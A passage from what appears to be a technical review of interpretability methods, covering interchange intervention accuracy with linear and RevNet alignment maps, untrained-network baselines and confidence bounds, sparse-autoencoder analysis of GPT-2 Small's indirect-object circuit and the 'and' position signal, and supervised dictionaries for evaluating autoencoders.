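Their experiments began with the equality task from the original DAS paper, $(w=x)=(y=z)$, and a three-layer network that solves it more than 99% of the time. With rotations, IIA for the two inner equalities fell substantially in the third layer. With a RevNet, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so IIA no longer gave evidence about where the network uses them. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

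For one hypothesis, that the network stores a copy of its first input, IIA stayed around 50% with every map. A RevNet could fit this hypothesis on 1,000 training swaps, with an IIA above 99% on those same swaps, but not on the full set of 1.28 million. The first input does seem to be recoverable from the activations, so the RevNet was probably too small to learn the full set.

In another experiment the right answer was known, because the researchers had trained the network to use a particular algorithm. The task has two equivalent forms,

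$$(p\wedge q)\vee(q\wedge r)=q\wedge(p\vee r),$$

where $p$, $q$ and $r$ each say whether two inputs are equal. They trained one network to compute the two brackets on the left as intermediate variables. With a rotation, its IIA in the second layer was perfect for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. For a network trained on the right-hand form, the figures were perfect and about 65%. With RevNets, both algorithms scored perfectly or nearly so on both networks. The rotation had identified the algorithm, and the extra flexibility destroyed the distinction.

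The language models came from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was IOI, and the hypothesis had a single variable, a binary version of the position signal that records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. The researchers patched the middle layer and trained each map on a million swaps. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a RevNet as the map, models of all four sizes had an IIA of about 100% before the language models had any training. The two smallest scored lower after training than before it.

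For the largest model, which starts to learn the task at around step 3,000, they also tracked how flexible the map had to be.

| Alignment map | IIA as Pythia-410M trains |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Rises with the model's own accuracy and approaches 100% only at the end |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Eventually reaches 100% |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly near 100%, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near 100% throughout, including at random weights |

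Training seems to arrange the information so that a simpler map can use it. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. Even the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task.

Failing to find a map is weak evidence too. On the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, so someone who stopped early would have concluded that there was no alignment. In a repeat with five versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds, the search failed on one that had learned the task, and the researchers suspect that the map was poorly trained.

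### The dilemma and the case for linear maps

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the model uses, like the distance in the polar example, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing from a high IIA. They have not agreed on how complex a map to allow. Researchers working on probes earlier never agreed on a limit either, and they faced a similar problem, since a sufficiently powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the model.

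A linear restriction could miss variables that a model stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable this way, although small recurrent networks do. It mentions features that need several dimensions at once, but those are still linear and DAS can handle them. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that none exist, since most searches have used linear methods. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of more complex representations and note that rotations fail on tasks that need a more flexible map. They recommend trying flexible maps when simple ones fail, with careful checks for spurious pathways.

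*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps because nonlinear ones "weaken what a successful abstraction certifies". The researcher lists the answers a variable can produce and states which one a swap should give. In a multiple-choice question, the variable might be the position of the correct option. If the model's answer to the source question is the fourth option, the swap should change its answer to the base question to that question's fourth option. The method reads the source answer from the model's own probabilities, so the researcher doesn't have to write an algorithm first or supply correct answers. It then learns a subspace and swaps it between runs, as DAS does.

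Staying linear also lets them compare the size of an edit with the size of the changes that ordinary swaps make. They point out that IIA depends only on the answer an algorithm gives after a swap, not on how the algorithm computes it, which is also why a lookup table can satisfy IIA.

I would not treat linearity as a sufficient safeguard, though, because Makelov and colleagues found an effective DAS direction in an MLP with random weights. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three more safeguards against maps made complex enough to pass the interchange test: giving each variable its own part of the network, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It says these reduce the problem but don't remove it.

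### New names and untrained baselines

Sutter and colleagues' main IOI test used new sentences, but their names also appeared in the map's training data. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find an alignment for the random Pythia-410M, even with a flexible map. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. The random network's perfect score therefore depended on names the map had already seen.

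Testing for generalisation is easy and catches the worst false positive, a random network that passes the interchange test. But the misleading MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found also worked on new names and a new template, so generalisation alone does not show that the model uses the variable.

A more general check is to run the whole analysis on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The error there was a missing statistical correction. The paper proposes comparing a result on the trained network with results on $B$ randomised copies:

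$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under 0.05. To apply this test to IIA, one has to train a new alignment map on each random network, because the flexibility of the search is also being tested.

In the paper's own experiments, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies. Much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

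On the IOI task, an eight-layer RevNet would fail this comparison, since random Pythia models also score about 100% with it. A rotation would probably pass. The comparison therefore gives researchers at least one practical way to decide when a map is too flexible. A stricter baseline would be a partly trained checkpoint, such as Pythia-410M shortly before step 3,000, when it has learned something about text but not yet this task.

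A higher IIA in a trained network than in a random one shows that training made a difference, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is right. The paper notes that two incompatible explanations can both have a high IIA. To distinguish them, it proposes further tests using interventions for which they predict different outputs.

### Groups of inputs that an average hides

Even with a sensible map, an intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute $(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$, where each $o$ is true half the time. They tested whether a site in layer 7 held the final answer and found an IIA of about 78%.

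Suppose the site holds only $o_3$. After a swap, the network combines the source's $o_3$ with the base's $o_1\wedge o_2$, but the hypothesis predicts the source's whole answer.

| Value of $o_1\wedge o_2$ | Share of pairs | Swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| False in both inputs | 56.25% | 100% |
| True in both inputs | 6.25% | 100% |
| Different in the two inputs | 37.5% | 50% |
| All pairs | 100% | 81.25% |

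The hypothesis does no better than chance on more than a third of the pairs, even though the expected average is close to the measured one and looks fairly good.

Li and colleagues' method finds such groups without prior knowledge of the cause, using only inputs that the model answers correctly.

1. Choose the task and a candidate site for the variable.
2. Swap the variable between pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the predicted answers.
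3. Search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either visible properties of the input or sparse autoencoder features.

In the logic task, the groups divided according to $o_1\wedge o_2$, so the researchers added it as a variable. Repeating the procedure at an earlier site separated out $o_1$. This recovered the full algorithm and showed that the network was not using the equivalent $(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee o_3)$.

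They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on lists of ten statements about who filled which container with which drink. The hypothesis was that the model retrieves an answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last, but failed for the six in between. Selecting new inputs by position alone gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them by sparse autoencoder features gave 98%.

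In their third case, a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B meant to hold the language spoken in a city had an IIA of 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Two English-speaking cities have the same language, so a swap between them should change nothing, and a subspace with no information about language would also pass. A high IIA within a group is therefore informative only if the variable takes different values within that group. Li and colleagues conclude that this subspace does not represent language in general.

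### Confidence bounds

IIA is also an estimate from a finite number of swaps, though papers usually report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides several. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance, then with probability $1-\delta$ the measured average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 2,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 3.0 percentage points.

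This guarantee fails if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop when they look good. To allow for that, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ at each $n$ with $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These values add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the interval is valid for every $n$ simultaneously. The margin widens to about 7.0 points at 2,000 swaps.

A second method narrows the interval further by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the true average as new scores arrive. If a value is correct, the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. If the money does grow that much, the method rejects the value. The intervals are much narrower when the scores vary little. For IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, the margin at 2,000 prompt pairs was about half a point. Asiaee needed 102 pairs to establish that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the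 logit difference on average, compared with 1,875 using the simpler method.

Researchers who test many sites and report the best one need a stricter threshold, for example $\delta$ divided by the number of sites. They also have to say which interventions the bound covers, because IIA can vary with the intervention. Asiaee simplified a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Its IIA was 99.0% when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

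Asiaee acknowledges that none of this tests whether the hypothesis describes the right causal structure. With enough swaps, an eight-layer RevNet on an untrained Pythia model would produce a very narrow interval close to 100%.

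## What sparse autoencoders showed about the position signal

An interchange test can only evaluate a variable that someone has already proposed. The obvious candidates for the position signal in GPT-2 Small were order (whether the repeated name came first or second) and distance (how far apart its two occurrences are). Wang and colleagues could not distinguish the two, and Makelov and colleagues changed both at once when they reversed the names. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) decomposed the heads' outputs with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need no hypothesis in advance. The features they found suggested that the model instead tracks whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

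In ordinary IOI sentences, "and" always joins the two names, so the first name is also the name before "and". Mueller and colleagues define the position signal in their benchmark by whether the subject comes first or second. No ordinary sentence could show that definition to be wrong, because the two readings predict different results only when some other word joins the names.

### Autoencoders for attention layers

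Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE for each attention layer of GPT-2 Small. They did not use the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, but a quantity from one step earlier. At position $t$, head $k$ first computes a weighted sum of its value vectors,

$$z_k(t)=\sum_{s\le t}a^k_{ts}\,v_k(s),$$

where $a^k_{ts}$ is its attention to position $s$ and $v_k(s)$ is what it reads there. Only then does it multiply the result by its output matrix. Each layer has 12 heads with 64 numbers each, and joining their vectors end to end gives a single vector $z$ of 768 numbers. The SAE decomposes this vector into feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, plus an error.

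An SAE trained on all the heads together can learn features that are spread over several of them. In a small two-layer model, for instance, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which" and draws substantially on three heads. An SAE trained on one head at a time could have missed it. Training on values from before the output matrix also keeps each head's numbers in their own block of $z$. After that matrix is applied, the layer adds all the heads' outputs together, and the sum doesn't show what each head contributed.

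The layer 5 SAE, which matters most here, has 49,152 features, of which about 20 are active at a time. Replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction increased GPT-2's prediction error on general text 15% as much as deleting the output did. Two of the researchers looked at 30 randomly chosen features and judged 80% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval 61% to 92%).

### Tracing a feature to its heads

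Because each head has its own block, a feature's direction $d_i$ splits into twelve pieces $d_{i,1},\dots,d_{i,12}$. The length of each piece indicates how much of the feature that head supplies:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

This weight-based attribution needs no input text. A second method, direct feature attribution (DFA), shows what activated the feature on a particular input. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constants, the feature's strength is a sum over heads,

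$$f_i^{\text{pre}}=\sum_k w_{i,k}\cdot z_k ,$$

where $w_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s piece of the encoder weights. Substituting the formula for $z_k$ breaks the sum down further, by the position each head read from:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}}(t)=\sum_k\sum_{s\le t}a^k_{ts}\,\big(w_{i,k}\cdot v_k(s)\big).$$

The attributions can disagree. The following example has two heads with two numbers each.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
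|---|---|---|
| Piece of the direction $d_i$ | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| Weight-based share | 43% | 57% |
| Piece of the encoder weights $w_i$ | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Output $z_k$ on this input | (3, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| DFA | 3.0 | 0.5 |

On this input, head 1 supplies six sevenths of the feature's strength, although the weights alone would suggest that head 2 contributes slightly more. DFA treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows what a head passed on but not why it attended where it did.

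Kissane and colleagues used the weight-based scores to list the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, and the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. We therefore can't infer what an induction head writes at the repeated name just from knowing that it is active there.

### Can the reconstruction replace the layer?

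An SAE trained on general text may discard information that a particular task needs. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested their SAEs on the IOI task before interpreting any features. They adapted a check from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), replacing each attention layer's output with its SAE reconstruction. They recorded the logit difference and the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities changed overall.

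| Layers | IOI heads they contain | Effect of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | duplicate-token | logit difference drops noticeably |
| 1–6 | previous-token, induction and one duplicate-token head | logit difference about the same |
| 7–8 | S-inhibition | logit difference drops noticeably |
| 9–11 | name movers and negative name movers | logit difference rises, but so does KL divergence |

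The last row would have looked like an improvement if the researchers had measured only the logit difference. They suspect that the late SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, which normally lower the right answer's logit. More generally, they suggest that middle layers contain broad features such as "this token is a repeat", while late layers contain separate features for individual names, each of which would be rare in the training text and hard for an SAE to learn. They did not test either explanation.

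The layers that pass include both layers with induction heads, so the SAEs can be used to study where the position signal is written, but not to follow it reliably through the S-inhibition heads to the output.

### Three features in layer 5

The search for features that matter covered the second occurrence of the subject's name (S2), where the induction heads write.

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and rewrite layer 5's attention output as features plus the SAE error. The sum is exactly the original activation, so the model's answer doesn't change.
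2. Set one feature's strength to zero, leave the other features and the error as they were, and let the rest of the model run.
3. Record the change in logit difference, and repeat for every feature.

Hundreds of features are active at S2 on at least one of the sentences, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when deleted individually. Deleting the SAE error had a comparatively minor effect, so the reconstruction had kept the important part. Kissane and colleagues then used path patching to remove features only from the input to the S-inhibition heads. The same three stood out, which places them on the route that Wang and colleagues had traced.

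The researchers next looked at the texts that activate each feature most strongly. All three features are active on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". The researchers also found similar features in layers 3 and 6.

| Feature (layer.number) | Active on |
|---|---|
| 5.7515 and 5.27535 | a repeated token that earlier stood before "and" |
| 5.44256 | a repeated token that earlier stood after "and" |
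| 6.17410 | a loosely matching repeat that earlier stood before "and" |
| 6.13836 | a repeated name that earlier stood before "and" |
| 3.7803 | a repeated token that earlier stood next to "and" or "or" |

Features 5.7515 and 5.27535 matter mostly in BABA sentences ("John and Mary … John"), and 5.44256 in ABBA sentences ("Mary and John … John"). All three layer 5 features come mainly from one induction head, 5.5. Judging by its attention pattern, the head seems to do the same thing in both kinds of sentence, but the features it writes differ.

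*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found "and" features at about the same time and traced where they came from, which shows how an induction head can pick up "and". The head attends from S2 to the token after S1. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", that token is "and", so the head only has to copy it. In the version that begins "When Mary and John went", the token is "went". Features in earlier layers already encode there that two names joined by "and" have just appeared, and the induction head copies that information instead.

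Ge and colleagues also found that the right answer activates different features in the two sentences. After "and", "Mary" activates a feature for the second item of a joined pair. At the start of the sentence, it activates a feature for an important person or thing mentioned for the first time. It can't activate a feature that depends on "and" there, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and "and" has not appeared yet. The two groups used different SAEs, so their agreement is some evidence that the "and" features are not an artifact of one SAE. But Ge and colleagues studied particular sentences and caution that their analysis might not generalise. They also calculated each feature's contribution rather than intervening on the model.

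### Why a feature's label needs an outside check

A description based on a feature's strongest examples can be accurate without showing what the feature does in a given task. For example, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 Small on 300 IOI sentences and compared the features active when the model failed with those active when it succeeded. They counted any next word except the right name as a failure, which is much stricter than checking which of the two names has the higher logit. By this measure, the model's accuracy was 79.7%.

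The feature most strongly associated with failure had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys, and was about 56 times stronger in failures on average. This was because in 45 of the sentences one person gives the other "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. The feature marked the word "keys" without causing the failures. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi deleted it at every position in the 45 sentences, the number of right answers went from three to two. It was also the strongest correlate of failure in only one of five runs with different random sentences, although the model did poorly on "keys" in all five.

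Kissane and colleagues guard against this by using SAEs to suggest a hypothesis and then testing it with experiments that involve no SAE. They also used this approach to study why GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. The SAE features suggested that head 5.1 specialises in repeats of two or more tokens, while head 5.5 needs only one matching token. The researchers first tested this on sequences of repeated random tokens, scoring each head by its average attention to the token that induction predicts. Head 5.1's score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once at least two tokens matched, while 5.5's was already 0.7 with one match. They then took longer repeats from real text and changed one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.

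This result also fits Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which includes head 5.5 but not 5.1. The IOI sentences repeat only one token, the name, and 5.5 handles this kind of match.

### Two noising experiments

To study the position signal, Kissane and colleagues replaced the whole attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from altered sentences. They then measured how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale where 100% is the logit difference in the unaltered model and 0% is the logit difference when both outputs at S2 are set to zero.

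The first experiment changed nearly everything except the repeated name's place relative to "and". The altered sentences had different random names, an opening such as "It was a nice day" that moved every name later in the sentence, and extra text that changed the distance between S1 and S2. The patched model kept 93% of the logit difference.

The second experiment replaced only the word "and", so the names, their order and their positions stayed the same. With "alongside" in its place, the logit difference fell to 43.6% of its original value. Five other replacements also lowered it, by widely varying amounts.

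| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 67.8% |
| "with" | 46.9% |
| "alongside" | 43.6% |
| comma | 34.5% |
| "besides" | 33.2% |
| "including" | 28.9% |

The first result partly answers the question that Wang and colleagues left open. Distance can't be the main content of the signal, since changing it, along with the names and absolute positions, caused a loss of only 7%. But the altered sentences still had the repeated name in the same place in the pair, so the remaining 93% fits "first or second" just as well as "before or after 'and'". The second experiment separates these readings, because replacing "and" should have caused no loss if the signal were only order.

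### Does the signal depend only on "and"?

Kissane and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that the name's position relative to "and" "solely" determines the signal, and they regard the experiments as confirming it. Yet the model kept more than two fifths of the logit difference when the source sentence contained no "and", so the patched outputs may also contain other information.

They might identify the repeated name, which "alongside" leaves unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' equation for the S-inhibition heads, the token signal accounts for 0.99 of a total of 3.30, or 30%. But replacing every name in the first experiment caused a loss of only 7 points, so little of that 30% seems to depend on what layers 5 and 6 write at S2. The S-inhibition heads can read "John" from the residual stream at S2, where the patch doesn't affect the token's own embedding.

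The outputs also contain information common to all IOI sentences. They may encode that the name is repeated but not where it first appeared, and they have a constant component that later layers depend on. Setting the outputs to zero removes all of this, and patching in outputs from any similar sentence restores it, so some of the 43.6% could be unrelated to position.

Finally, the outputs may hold position information that doesn't require "and". If we assume for simplicity that the contributions are additive, the figures divide roughly as follows.

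| Contribution | Estimate | How we get it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, absolute positions and distance | 7 | lost in the first experiment |
| Place relative to "and" | 56 | lost in the second |
| Common content, plus any position information without "and" | 37 | the remainder |

The word "solely" is right only if the last row is entirely common content. That is possible, but neither experiment separates the two parts of the row.

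The other replacements make it doubtful that the signal requires the token "and" itself. If it did, every replacement should remove the same amount of the signal, but "plus" left more than twice as much as "including". The features may respond partly to other words that join two things, with "plus" the closest substitute for "and". The layer 3 feature supports this, since it is also active after "or" and, in one printed example, after "&". The comparison between "plus" and "including" is imperfect, because "Mary including John" is odd English and may disrupt the outputs in other ways. Still, the evidence fits better with a signal for a name's place in a joined pair, with "and" as its strongest cue, than with a signal for one particular word.

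Another patching experiment could help test whether the position signal depends only on "and". The source sentences would all use "alongside" instead of "and", with the names in the original order in half of them and reversed in the other half. If the signal depends only on "and", the order of the names in the source should make no difference. If the model keeps less of the logit difference when the names are reversed, some information about order remains without "and".

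The size of the remainder also depends on the zero baseline. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline for their general measure of SAE quality, and the same concern applies here. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0, and it falls to 0 when the outputs are zero but only to 1.0 when they take average values. Keeping 43% relative to zero leaves a logit difference of 1.72, which is 0.72 out of 3.0, or 24%, relative to the average. The 93% would only fall to 91%. A gentler baseline could therefore make the claim about "and" look stronger even though the model behaves the same.

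### Matching queries with keys

The "and" features are at S2, but the model has to use them at the last token (END), where a name mover copies one of the names. Kissane and colleagues followed one route in detail, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, and asked how it affects 9.9's attention to the second name in the sentence.

If we hold 8.6's attention and the rescaling steps fixed, the route's contribution to the attention score is linear in what layer 5 writes and linear in what the residual stream holds at the second name. Both can be expanded into SAE features, so the contribution becomes a sum over pairs:

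$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j}f_i\,g_j\,\big(u_i\,W_{OV}^{8.6}\,W_{QK}^{9.9}\,r_j^{\top}\big)+\text{terms with an SAE error}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of a layer 5 feature and $u_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. $W_{OV}^{8.6}$ combines the value and output matrices of head 8.6, and $W_{QK}^{9.9}$ combines the query and key matrices of head 9.9. On the key side, $g_j$ and $r_j$ are the strength and direction of a feature in the residual stream at the second name. The number in brackets depends only on weights. If it is −0.5 for a pair of features with strengths 3 and 2, that pair lowers the attention score by 3.

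Eight of the very many possible pairs explain 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 sentences. They combine four layer 5 features with two residual stream features that are active on names following "and". The ablations had already found three of the layer 5 features, and the fourth is for a repeat that came after "and". Terms that involve an SAE error explain about 15%. The features therefore give a readable description of most, but far from all, of this route's effect on the score.

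The signs of the scores were partly unexpected. In "Mary and John … John", the second name is the wrong answer, and the pairs lower 9.9's attention to it, as expected from Wang and colleagues' name for the S-inhibition heads. In "John and Mary … John", the second name is the right answer, and the pairs raise attention to it. So the same head sometimes directs attention to the indirect object rather than away from the subject. On this route, the position signal switches 9.9 between attending to the name after "and" and avoiding it.

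Patching the output of 8.6 could not have distinguished the two mechanisms, because both move the logit difference the same way. But the decomposition covers only one route to one head at one pair of positions, and it explains attention scores rather than the model's final answer. Researchers at Anthropic later described QK attributions in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a similar decomposition meant to explain why a head attends where it does.

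### Later evidence without autoencoders

Other methods support the idea of a switch. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick analysed the model's weights to find the subspaces through which heads pass information to each other. They report that scaling one component of an inhibition head's output was enough to make a name mover attend to the other name. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. The component works regardless of which names are in the sentence, as a position signal should. The experiment shows how the signal affects the name mover, but not which words in the sentence set the signal.

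*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. For a head attending between two positions, the method splits the query and key into pieces, each written by one earlier component along one direction that the head can read. It then removes the pieces with the largest effect until the attention falls below a threshold. Finally, a language model describes each removed piece from the texts where it is strongest.

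In GPT-2 Small, the circuits divided cleanly into one group for ABBA and one for BABA, with no clear grouping by wording. Head 9.9 received very different signals in the two groups. In a BABA sentence about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last token. This match makes 9.9 attend more to "Kelly", which agrees with Kissane and colleagues' finding that S-inhibition heads can raise attention to the correct name. In the ABBA example, the correct name comes first and can't be marked as the second item, so the circuit relies on vaguer features for words that complete or repeat a structure.

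The label describes a place in a pair and doesn't mention "and", which fits the broader reading of the noising results but isn't strong evidence for it. All of these sentences join the names with "and", and the language model's description may be too imprecise to distinguish the two readings. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed a test of whether their descriptions picked out the right texts better than random ones, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

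### From one route to a whole circuit

Kissane and colleagues did not trace a complete circuit of features from input to answer. The SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 distort the model's behavior on the task too much, and the researchers' method of using DFA to trace one feature back to another stops at every MLP, because DFA cannot split the output of a nonlinear step into a sum of contributions. They also call their interpretation of the causally important features shallow. Further study might show that features 5.7515 and 5.27535, which currently have the same description, respond to different things.

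In larger models, an SAE trained on attention outputs may have far fewer usable features than its dictionary size suggests. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B have many more dead features, which are practically never active, than SAEs trained on its residual stream. In layer 7, with 32 features active at a time, 85–94% of the dictionary was dead, depending on its size. The paper links the dead features to the attention outputs varying in relatively few dimensions.

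It is also unclear whether other models use the same signal. When Franco and colleagues traced Pythia-160M on IOI sentences, its circuits fell into many small groups based on the wording of the templates rather than the order of the names. Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 Small and solves the same task, so even a similar model may find the right name in a different way.

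## Grading sparse autoencoders against features built from labels

The SAEs that pointed to the word "and" also distorted GPT-2 Small's behavior when their reconstructions replaced certain layers. Researchers would benefit from knowing beforehand how far to trust an SAE, but they can't compare its features with the model's true features, which are unknown. The training loss is a poor substitute for that comparison because it rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features, and an SAE can produce these with the wrong features.

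Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial activations to show that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 features. When every direction was equally common, one popular design explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among its features. A top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, found 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-K SAE found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all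 of them common ones.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed testing SAEs on a task whose variables researchers already understand. They used labelled IOI sentences to build a dictionary of features by hand, then measured how close SAEs came to it. The paper's first version, from May 2024, was fairly negative about SAEs, but the version published in 2025 was much more positive.

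### A dictionary made from averages

The supervised dictionary describes each IOI sentence by three attributes: the indirect object's name (IO), the subject's name (S) and the position (Pos), which records whether the indirect object comes first or second. Each value of each attribute has its own vector. The vector for Mary as the indirect object is the average activation over sentences where she has that role, minus the average over all sentences:

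$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}}=\mathbb E[a\mid \text{IO=Mary}]-\mathbb E[a].$$

Because the three attributes vary independently in the dataset, the other two average out. The reconstruction of an activation adds the relevant vectors to the overall average:

$$\hat a=\mathbb E[a]+u_{\text{IO}}+u_{\text{S}}+u_{\text{Pos}} .$$

Here is an example with two-dimensional activations.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
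| Overall average | (1, 1) |
| Mary as indirect object | (2, 0) |
| Mike as indirect object | (0, 2) |
| John as subject | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Indirect object comes first | (0, 1) |

For "When Mary and John … John", the reconstruction is (3.5, 1.5). Suppose the real activation is (3.6, 1.4). To change Mary to Mike, we subtract one vector and add the other:

$$(3.6,\,1.4)-(2,\,0)+(0,\,2)=(1.6,\,3.4).$$

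The reconstruction error of (0.1, −0.1) stays in the edited activation. If the dictionary separates the attributes properly, the model should now behave as if the sentence had begun "When Mike and John".

The researchers computed these vectors from 20,000 sentences for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the circuit's 26 heads. With enough data, an attribute that no linear probe can recover from the activations gets vectors near zero, so including an irrelevant attribute does little harm. Including two attributes that always change together is worse, because the sum counts the same difference twice. For correlated attributes, the researchers recommend fitting all the vectors jointly by least squares.

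Each vector in the supervised dictionary has a fixed strength, whereas an SAE feature can be weak or strong. The dictionary is therefore less flexible than an SAE, but it suits a task in which the name either is Mary or isn't.

### Three tests

The same tests apply to the supervised dictionary and to SAEs. The interventions change the outputs of a group of heads at once, such as all the S-inhibition heads, because changing one head often has too little effect.

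**Sufficiency and necessity.** To test sufficiency, the researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much of the logit difference remains. To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average activation plus the error. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, this should do as much damage as mean ablation. With LD for the logit difference, the score is

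$$1-\frac{|\text{LD}_{\text{removed}}-\text{LD}_{\text{mean}}|}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{mean}}|}.$$

If the logit difference is 3.3 normally, 0.9 after mean ablation and 1.5 after removing the reconstruction, the score is 1 − 0.6/2.4 = 0.75.

**Sparse control.** This test measures whether changing a few features can change one attribute. It doesn't require anyone to know what the features mean.

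1. Choose a source sentence and a counterfactual sentence that differs from it in one attribute. Save both activations, $a_s$ and $a_t$, and decompose them into features.
2. List the features active in the source as candidates for removal, and those active in the counterfactual as candidates for addition.
3. Make the change that brings the edited activation closest to $a_t$. Repeat until $k$ features have changed.
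4. Put the edited activation into the source run and record the next token the model predicts. Check whether it is the same as when $a_t$ itself is patched in.

The share of edits that pass the last step is the edit accuracy. Steps 2 and 3 are a greedy search for the sets of removed features $R$ and added features $A$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert a_s-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i d_i+\sum_{i\in A}\beta_i d_i-a_t\Big\rVert ,$$

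where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the features' strengths in the two activations. Finding the best sets exactly would take too long.

An SAE could do well on this test without separating the attributes at all. If it had one feature for each combination of names and position, which would take roughly 100,000 features, swapping a single feature would replace the entire description of the sentence. The researchers therefore also measure the share of the reconstruction that an edit removes. A feature's share is

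$$w_i=\frac{f_i d_i\cdot(\hat a-b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert\hat a-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2},$$

and the shares of all active features add up to 1. In the example above, with the overall average in place of $b_{\text{dec}}$, Mary's vector has a share of 5/6.5, or 0.77. An SAE edit that removes about 77% of the reconstruction is therefore reasonable there, while one that removes all of it is not.

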